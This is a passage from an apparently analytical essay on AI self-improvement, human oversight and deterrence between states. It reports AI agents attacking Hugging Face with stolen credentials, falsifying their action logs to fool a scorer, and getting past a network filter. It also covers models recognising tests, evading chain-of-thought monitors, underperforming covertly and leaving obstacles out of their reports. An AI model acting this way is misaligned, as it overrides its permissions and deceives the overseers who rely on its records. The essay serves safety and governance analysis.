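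The two sides mostly agree about the facts, and much of their dispute depends on the word "or" in the UN panel's definition. Russell is right by that definition because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents. But OpenAI could still stop them once it knew, so their actions were unauthorised but not unstoppable. The best argument for this milder reading is that the agents depended on OpenAI's computers, though that argument had weakened by 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

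### Models that recognise tests

Developers test models to learn how they would behave unsupervised, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Apollo therefore warned that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour is not substantial evidence that the model is aligned or misaligned, Transformer reports.

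A simple calculation illustrates Apollo's point. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then

measured misbehaviour = (1 − share of tests recognised) × misbehaviour when unaware

If a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, recognising 41% of tests gives a measured rate of about 3%. Recognising 95% gives a measured rate of 0.25%, even though the model's behaviour outside tests is the same. On this assumption, a measured rate that stays level while recognition rises would mean that the model misbehaves more often when it doesn't recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (its published account of the model's tests and safeguards), which thezvi quotes, describes this pattern. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising them. thezvi concludes that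 OpenAI is losing ground.

Awareness can also distort results in the opposite direction, because an agent that mistakes a real person for a character in an exercise may do things to that person that it would otherwise avoid. That would make the 2026 incidents look worse than they were. AISI can't yet determine when its agents had evidence that their actions were real, and describes its findings so far as mixed. The October experiment is less reassuring, because after researchers moved it to a copy of Epoch's website, some agents detected the switch and went back to the real one.

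### Reasoning that monitors can read less well

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called the chain of thought, which other AI models can monitor for signs of trouble. METR relied on it to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Without readable reasoning, the theory that the agents were stealing answers might still be accepted.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought has become a less reliable source of evidence. Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to underperform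 covertly on its own initiative, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide, so they show its ability to hide rather than its tendency to. OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is encouraging, but the flags cover only what the monitors caught, and some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to read.

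Monitors can watch actions instead of reasoning. Forkast reports that Astra is easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor sees only actions, and that the industry is moving in this direction. The July incident suggests a weakness in that approach. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% falsified parts of it in small trials. They showed no such interest in altering their reasoning. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but the false record would also have misled people reading it.

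Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to monitor. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card reports that the model evades chain-of-thought monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, although thezvi notes that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that greater use of "opaque recurrence", in which a model carries its thinking forward as numbers rather than words, could destroy this kind of monitoring.

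### Approval without review

People could also lose the human check while every system follows its instructions, as in the earlier example of the engineer who keeps approving changes that come faster than she can read them. No system has to escape or have a goal of its own. Of the requirements listed above, this route involves only the failure to notice.

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes to its code each week, ten of them seriously flawed, and has time to read 100 chosen at random. Even if the reviewers never misjudge what they read, they will catch one flawed change a week on average, and none in about a third of weeks. They could ask an AI system to pick out or summarise the changes that matter, but their approval would then depend on how well the system did so.

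Three METR investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At an assumed average of two million tokens each, one person reading full-time would need roughly 65 years to finish them. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went uncorrected for some time. METR acknowledges that it had to defer to them substantially, and it can't rule out that they deliberately misled it.

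In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, and it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it. A person who saw only these write-ups could easily have decided not to investigate further.

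METR also writes that it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help. A laboratory in a race faces a similar choice between relying on AI and taking longer. Reports from the AI systems themselves may not make up for less human checking. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra and a related model were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also lists corrupted research among the dangers of AI that improves AI. A model could alter results or give a misleading account of an experiment, and if automatic checks and human review both missed the flaw, it could compromise the safety measures for later models.

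This route is slower than an escape and easier to reverse, since a laboratory that recognises the problem can slow its output and review more of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats such a loss as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. That could happen if nobody left understood the work well enough to review it, or if stopping had become too disruptive to consider. The maintainer who turned down the malicious code in AISI's test still knew enough to judge it and was free to refuse it.

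## Thresholds for self-improvement and what follows when they are reached

AI companies have tried to decide in advance when someone must consider refusing. They do this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stated safeguards are required. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced, a week apart, that they had reached thresholds for AI that improves AI. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications, and OpenAI released its model the day it made its announcement.

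### How the companies define the thresholds

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model is High for self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept as a sign of that either an agent that is a superhuman research scientist or a generational improvement (such as the step from its o1 model to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, which could change this wording. OpenAI still used the names High and Critical in November.

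Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach its threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

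The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar pair of levels. AI reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework gives no figure for "substantially".

| Threshold | Main evidence | Who decides | What should follow |
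|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Tests of research engineering, plus judgement | Management, advised by an internal safety group. The board can reverse the decision | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for months | The same | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated research | Ability to replace all researchers, or a doubled pace | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Planned work on security, logging and alignment tests, and outside review of risk reports |
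| Google DeepMind, both levels | Early-warning tests | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security, and a review of the safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |

Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress is double the normal pace, and OpenAI's threshold for Critical is five times. The gap is larger than those multiples suggest because growth compounds. In the example in Anthropic's policy, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Double the pace fits two such years into one, so the scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9). At five times the pace, it would grow about 59,000-fold. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has risen about 1.9 times is therefore close to Anthropic's threshold but would be far below OpenAI's.

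Anthropic also clarified in July what a doubling means. Suppose researchers run out of easy ideas, so that progress without AI would fall from 15 index points a year to 7.5, and AI brings it back up to 15. AI has doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as reached, because the overall pace is no faster than before and may stay level. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it would be a poor test of human control, since half the laboratory's progress would already come from AI.

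### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below that level. OpenAI says none of the earlier GPT-5.6 models had reached High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the first model the company is deploying externally at this level, so a model used only inside the company could have reached it earlier.

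The card describes five tests, which thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) reproduces:

- Internal Research Debugging gives the model code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and asks what went wrong.
- KernelGen 1P asks for a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program, with the same output.
- NanoGPT asks the model to shorten the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy.
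- PostTrainBench Lite asks it to improve an already-trained model at a given task on a fixed budget of time and compute.
- MLE-Bench Revised asks it to train a model on competition data, then ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

In all five tests, somebody else has chosen the problem and the result is easy to check. That makes them suitable for the High threshold, which describes an engineering assistant. They are much less informative about the Critical threshold, which describes a research scientist, because a scientist also has to choose the problem, and agents did badly at that in the studies by Kirgis and colleagues.

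Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too few to give a good picture, but adequate when combined with what OpenAI's staff have seen in daily use. He calls the improvement on NanoGPT a huge jump and wants OpenAI to explain why some other scores fell. He also notes that Astra and Sol score very close together on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, even though only Astra is rated High. The index and the rating could both be right, because a general index can hide a large difference in one skill. But because the two models score so closely, the rating depends heavily on a few research tests and on OpenAI's judgement of them.

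The rating may have come late. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000, roughly an engineer's salary. The research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. OpenAI's researchers therefore had their assistants, at least in quantity, three months before the company rated a model High. The quality may have fallen short, since staff still had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed.

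The case against a Critical rating looks strong on the 2025 definition. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is still March 2028, and Help Net Security reports that its agents rarely did high-level planning. But the definition has a weakness. If each generation takes about four weeks and OpenAI waits three months to confirm that the pace will last, it will have built three more generations before concluding that it should have stopped. The other sign, a superhuman research agent, could in principle appear sooner, but none of the five tests would identify one.

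### The safeguards on Astra

Besides corrupted research, OpenAI worries about a model like this obtaining credentials or model weights and running without authorisation. The company therefore expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment around training and testing. It also allowed only a smaller group of approved users to use the version that refuses fewer hacking requests. thezvi thinks these measures have some value but doubts they would be enough "if it mattered most".

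In September, OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation before staff could use the model internally. This safeguard comes at the right time, before the model can help build its successor. But it is only as good as the evaluation, and Astra often recognises when it is being tested. For the first time, OpenAI also gave other models a significant part in supervising the training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If people rely on those models to flag problems, a blind spot the models share with Astra could let problems go unnoticed.

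### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic disclosed its finding in a document for investors, and Zinner compared three versions of that document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

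There is a good argument for letting a company count what it expects from future models, as Anthropic did. Benchmark scores come out after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will make its safety decision too late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic hasn't named the models it has in mind or said how much acceleration it expects and when, and it removed its forecasts, among other material, from METR's public report.

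A precise threshold helps little when the measurement is imprecise, as the figures from the summer show. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in mid-July, but nobody could say so with much confidence because the estimate was within 2% of it.

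In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should also have found its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be over the threshold. Anthropic estimated that its pace with that model was 1.88 times the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits of the trend gave 2 or more. He thinks a company with those results can't say with confidence that it is below 2. METR had also tested an earlier version that was better at AI research than the released one, and he thinks Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay under the threshold, though he has no direct evidence of that. The gap between the two versions matters anyway, because the stronger one is the one that could speed up research inside the company.

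Whether he is right depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, and a one-in-three chance that the model was over it would hardly have qualified. Under the current policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is, so the company can treat it as not met at an estimate of 1.88. Mowshowitz's numbers concern only the pace, however. Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that AI caused much of the increase and likely that the acceleration would continue.

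### What Anthropic has to do now

Anthropic's threshold brings in a human check on whether development continues, but the policy leaves that decision mostly to the people who run the company. Staff draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development continues. They share the decision only afterwards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest in the company's governance.

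Anthropic's board and trust must approve a report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway. This gives them the power to refuse when pressure to continue is greatest. However, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

For a model over the threshold, Anthropic must obtain an external review if the public report leaves out information that readers need to judge it. The reviewer receives the private report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly. The review could therefore arrive five weeks after the board first saw the report, although Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to follow the reviewer's conclusions.

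At this threshold, Anthropic also plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans to run experimental security projects and examine Claude's tendencies in more depth. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that no insider, including its chief executive, could cause a catastrophe, and it should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

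In the document for investors, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work, and that people may find those processes hard to understand and control. This is premise 3, which Anthropic presents as a business risk just after announcing that its threshold is met. The logs would help with this risk only if someone can still understand them, and Anthropic plans to have AI do much of the reading.

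### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a firmer promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place.

Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February and now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model over the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has to match them. Outside these cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

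Neither situation seems to apply at the moment. thezvi reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied on Epoch's index, so Anthropic can hardly be sure of a large lead. Strong evidence about every rival's safety case would also be hard to get, because so much of the relevant material is confidential. A promise to stop would matter most in a close race with limited information, but in that case Anthropic has promised only to consider stopping.

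The company's reason is that one developer's restraint may not make the world safer. If it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace of development and it could no longer do safety research on the best models. That argument is serious, but every competitor can make it, and if they all act on it, nobody will pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, adds that the old promise was never as binding as people thought, since the company could revise the policy and had said it might if others made no similar commitments.

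GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. One difference from the nuclear case is that the officers who disbelieved false alarms had every reason to hope they were right, while Anthropic's leaders would be refusing something they want. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" on self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

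### What made companies stop in 2026

Developers did stop work several times in 2026, but the self-improvement thresholds had little to do with it.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some for GPT-6 Astra, for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise its standards for alignment. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills that summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

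OpenAI stopped work again in September, pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that the company did so, and ended one training run, after an agent in that run got past a network filter on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Within days, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later.

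These pauses are evidence that people at the companies can still refuse, even at some disadvantage to themselves. Most came only after something had gone wrong. The shelved release is the clearest exception, because staff acted on a test result before the public had the model. OpenAI chose when each pause began, what it covered and when the conditions for ending it were met.

Some of the improvements look substantial. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect such limits, so a real improvement is plausible. But a model that recognised the trap would also leave the targets alone, and only two months earlier OpenAI's agents had surprised the company in a setting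 it thought it understood.

Thresholds did contribute to one delay. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and it held back parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient, and the release began two days later. This is probably the best guide to what OpenAI would do if a model reached the Critical level for self-improvement. It would slow down and add safeguards, then decide for itself whether they were good enough. OpenAI had some idea of what its safeguards against hacking had to prevent, but it says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, Help Net Security reports.

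### Who else could say stop

Several proposals from the autumn would bring in people from outside the companies. In September, Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for independent evaluators embedded in the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, promised to match that commitment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

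Embedded evaluators would fix one weakness of the present system, since they could see a problem as it develops instead of reading about it in a report. METR's weeks at Anthropic suggest how much difference access makes, but also its limits, because Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company's leaders and perhaps the public. Unless the agreement gives the evaluator a veto, the chief executive still decides whether to stop.

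The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" isn't binding, but a laboratory would have to stop if its researchers refused to work, whatever its policy allowed. Employees have less of this power as AI takes over more of the research. If Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers, which is the first of the two routes to its threshold, the company could carry on without them.

On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls. The companies agreed to have an outside auditor and a board committee oversee safety. A determined committee could press management or ask the full board to act. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives the government no power to halt a project.

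In its own policy, Anthropic recommends a stronger arrangement for the long run, in which third parties would govern all the leading developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether the arguments are adequate. If such a body could act on its judgement, someone with no stake in the race could refuse to let a developer proceed. OpenAI has asked for a more modest legal requirement that companies disclose their progress towards self-improvement.

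A group of California non-profits has gone to court instead. According to EconoTimes, their complaint names seven legal entities belonging to five groups of AI developers. The non-profits want a judge to bar these companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. Granting the second request would legally require a human check on AI research. The court could enforce that order, whereas nobody can enforce the companies' policies or the accord. But the non-profits would first have to persuade the court that it has grounds to intervene.

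## Deterrence between states and against an AI system

A California court has no authority over a laboratory in Beijing, so a government that fears a rival's self-improving AI can negotiate, live with the risk or threaten to stop the project by force. Such a threat would be a form of deterrence, but the government would be trying to prevent a research project instead of a nuclear attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

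Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version of this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without bringing on its own ruin. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is the former head of Google who wanted somebody with a hand on the plug. Under MAIM, the hand could belong to a foreign government. The argument goes roughly like this:

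1. A country with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work) could dominate its rivals. A country that lost control of it would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals can't trust that country to avoid both outcomes.
3. They can wreck its project before it succeeds, because AI development depends on large, exposed data centres and fragile supply chains.
4. Each country knows this, so it has a reason not to start.

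The trigger is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) define in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. A country whose researchers still directed the work would not set off a response. The threat would therefore protect a human check on AI research, although it would come from outside the country that has to keep the check.

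If a country crossed the line, its rivals would respond in stages:

1. covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run
2. open cyberattacks
3. physical attacks on data centres
4. wider hostilities, including against targets that have nothing to do with AI

Starting with the mildest response gives the other side a chance to back down. Governments would also explain in advance what they would respond to and how. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow inspections, to prevent attacks on data centres that only run chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja add that countries should avoid hardening their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as drastic escalation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a nuclear precedent for staying vulnerable on purpose, since it limited each side's defences.

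Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to act against a rival's AI project before it succeeds, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The state therefore needs no second-strike capability, and the threat can deter even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage. But the state has to detect the project in time and be able to reach it.

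*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why something has to take the place of the second strike. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to carry out, wins a prize V with probability π, and otherwise brings destruction D. Striking is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 50% chance of success requires a prize worth about 1,000, and one with a 10% chance requires about 9,000. Second-strike forces deter by lowering π, the chance of success. In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), D doesn't affect the decision, however large it is, because a country that waits suffers the same catastrophe if its rival goes ahead. This result holds only if waiting makes nobody safer. MAIM is meant to change that by enabling a country that waits to stop its rival too.

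### Seeing the loop from outside

A nuclear test releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. Inspectors can also measure weapons directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet-designed missiles that looked identical from the outside. A treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. AI has no comparable measurement that experts everywhere would accept.

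A self-improvement loop may be hard to detect from outside, because a data centre draws much the same power whether people or agents chose the experiments it is running. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that MAIM relies too heavily on monitoring chips, data centres and computing power, because better algorithms can matter as much and are harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The commentary also points out that many laboratories would need watching, and that spying to monitor a rival looks a lot like spying to copy it.

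METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and could still only roughly estimate the company's speed-up. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information, and it would also need to know whether people still directed the research.

Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms. Suppose it watches 50 foreign projects, one of which has crossed the line, and judges each project correctly 90% of the time. It would raise about five false alarms and probably one true one, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. AI Frontiers warns that each side might expect the other to attack on suspicion and so attack first.

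An analyst in Petrov's position would want to wait for better evidence. David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, thinks recursive self-improvement could be over in days or weeks, which would leave little time to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections. The time needed to train each new generation of models supports their estimate, unless most of the gains come from changes that require no training.

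### Agreeing on the line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the line that countries must not cross. A country must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the line, and other countries must be able to monitor whether it has been crossed and explain clearly where it is.

AI research is likely to be automated gradually, which makes all three conditions hard to meet. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from 26% to 40%, then 60%, then 90%, no single increase would obviously justify an attack. Rivals may also disagree about where the line should be. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which work in the same city, chose thresholds of two and five times the normal pace.

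Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive the attack would have to be. Governments can clarify a vague line by talking, and if talking fails, they can use mild sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a government that shuts down another country's power grid knows what it has done, whereas a laboratory could cross the line without realising it. Anthropic has warned investors of a similar risk.

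Inspections would help, but MIRI thinks the plan for getting them is circular. Countries are supposed to gain access by threatening sabotage, but they need access to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor either more easily, though such a line would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

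### Sabotage that only delays

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers track training closely and can restore a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a laboratory's chips and progress were proportional to computing power, a year's work would take about thirteen and a half months. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other, but both keep making progress, more slowly.

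Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage has lost the project anyway. Let W be the value of winning, p the chance that sabotage succeeds, and C whatever sabotage costs beyond the loss of the project. The country will go ahead if

(1 − p) × W > p × C

If C is zero, any chance of winning is worth taking. If C is a quarter of W, the country holds back only when p is above 80%. Raising C would mean attacking things other than the project, so MIRI expects MAIM to shift gradually from denial (making the project fail) towards punishment (making the country suffer for trying), which is usually less stable than denial.

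Hendrycks and Khoja have a reasonable reply. They would tie the threat to especially risky methods such as recursion, so a country that complied could continue supervised research and keep much of its value. MAIM also only has to hold for some years, until states can set up an arrangement they can verify. A country that hardens its project will spend heavily on defence and reveal its intentions, and the largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat.

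If hardening worked anyway, MAIM would become more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that rivals who could no longer hack or sabotage a project could threaten it only with missiles. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) nevertheless recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint.

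Both sides of this dispute can appeal to the Cold War. Stability between the nuclear powers depended on their protecting their missiles and leaving their cities exposed. A data centre resembles both the missile and the city, since it produces the capability that rivals fear and is also what its owner stands to lose. MAIM therefore looks more plausible as a way to gain time than as a lasting counterpart to nuclear deterrence.

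### Would advanced AI undo nuclear deterrence?

The value of winning (W) depends heavily on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, Lawfare, 2025) argues that this matters more than who develops AGI first, because the winner won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and everyone is in danger if it fails, whoever wins.

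Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, predicts that superintelligent AI will find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, says there is a great deal of hype about the military effects of AI, especially within the AI industry. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discussed the main ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence in 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview recorded in November 2025.

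| Target | How AI might help an attacker | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combining data from thousands of sensors and underwater drones | Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and decoys can play recordings of submarines |
| Mobile missile launchers | Picking launchers out of satellite images | Netting, tunnels, dummy launchers, and moving at night or faster |
| Missiles in flight | Better missile defence | Decoys cost less than interceptors |
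| Command systems | Cyberattacks that block or delay a launch order | Backups, deep bunkers, and orders that leaders give in advance |

The physical limits are most convincing for submarines. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, and only low-frequency sound travels far through water, which distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would also have to find all of them at once. If it had an independent 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would find all ten only about 60% of the time. A single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances may not be independent, though, because one breakthrough in sensing could reveal the whole fleet.

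Mobile launchers are easier targets because AI is already good at finding a familiar shape in a mass of images. Their defence relies on countermeasures, many of them cheap. Command systems may be the weakest point. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly, but an attacker might hack the systems that carry launch orders. Even a temporary failure of these systems could give the attacker time to hunt down the launchers and submarines.

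An attacker can't rehearse any of this on the real target, and a trial cyberattack on a nuclear network could itself start a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would risk the country on an AI system's assessment that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. If 5% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, it could still do terrible damage to the United States. This argument assumes that leaders are cautious. Most have been, but some leaders in past nuclear crises weren't.

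According to Winter-Levy, deterrence also depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast threatened states adapt. If AI improves faster, there may be periods when an arsenal is vulnerable, or when its owner thinks it is. A rival's armed forces take time to adopt new technology, which gives the threatened state longer to respond.

The fear that AI could find submarines might weaken the human check on nuclear weapons, even if no AI system ever finds one. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to protect their ability to retaliate. The United States might let more people order a launch, so that killing the president wouldn't prevent retaliation. Other countries might build automatic systems that fire unless somebody sends a coded message at regular intervals. A person would then have to act to prevent a launch, as with Schmidt's plug, rather than to order one. Goldstein and Salib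 call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

If nuclear deterrence holds, it will protect only what a country would risk nuclear war to defend. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A country with far better AI might therefore win conventional wars without attacking its nuclear rivals' own territory.

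### Can people deter an AI system?

People could deter an AI system only if it valued something it could lose, understood what it must not do, believed the threat, and expected to avoid the penalty by complying. The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence on all four conditions.

The agents behaved as if they valued a passing score, but they showed less concern for themselves. Threatening to end one agent's run would have achieved little because others could use its notes to continue the work.

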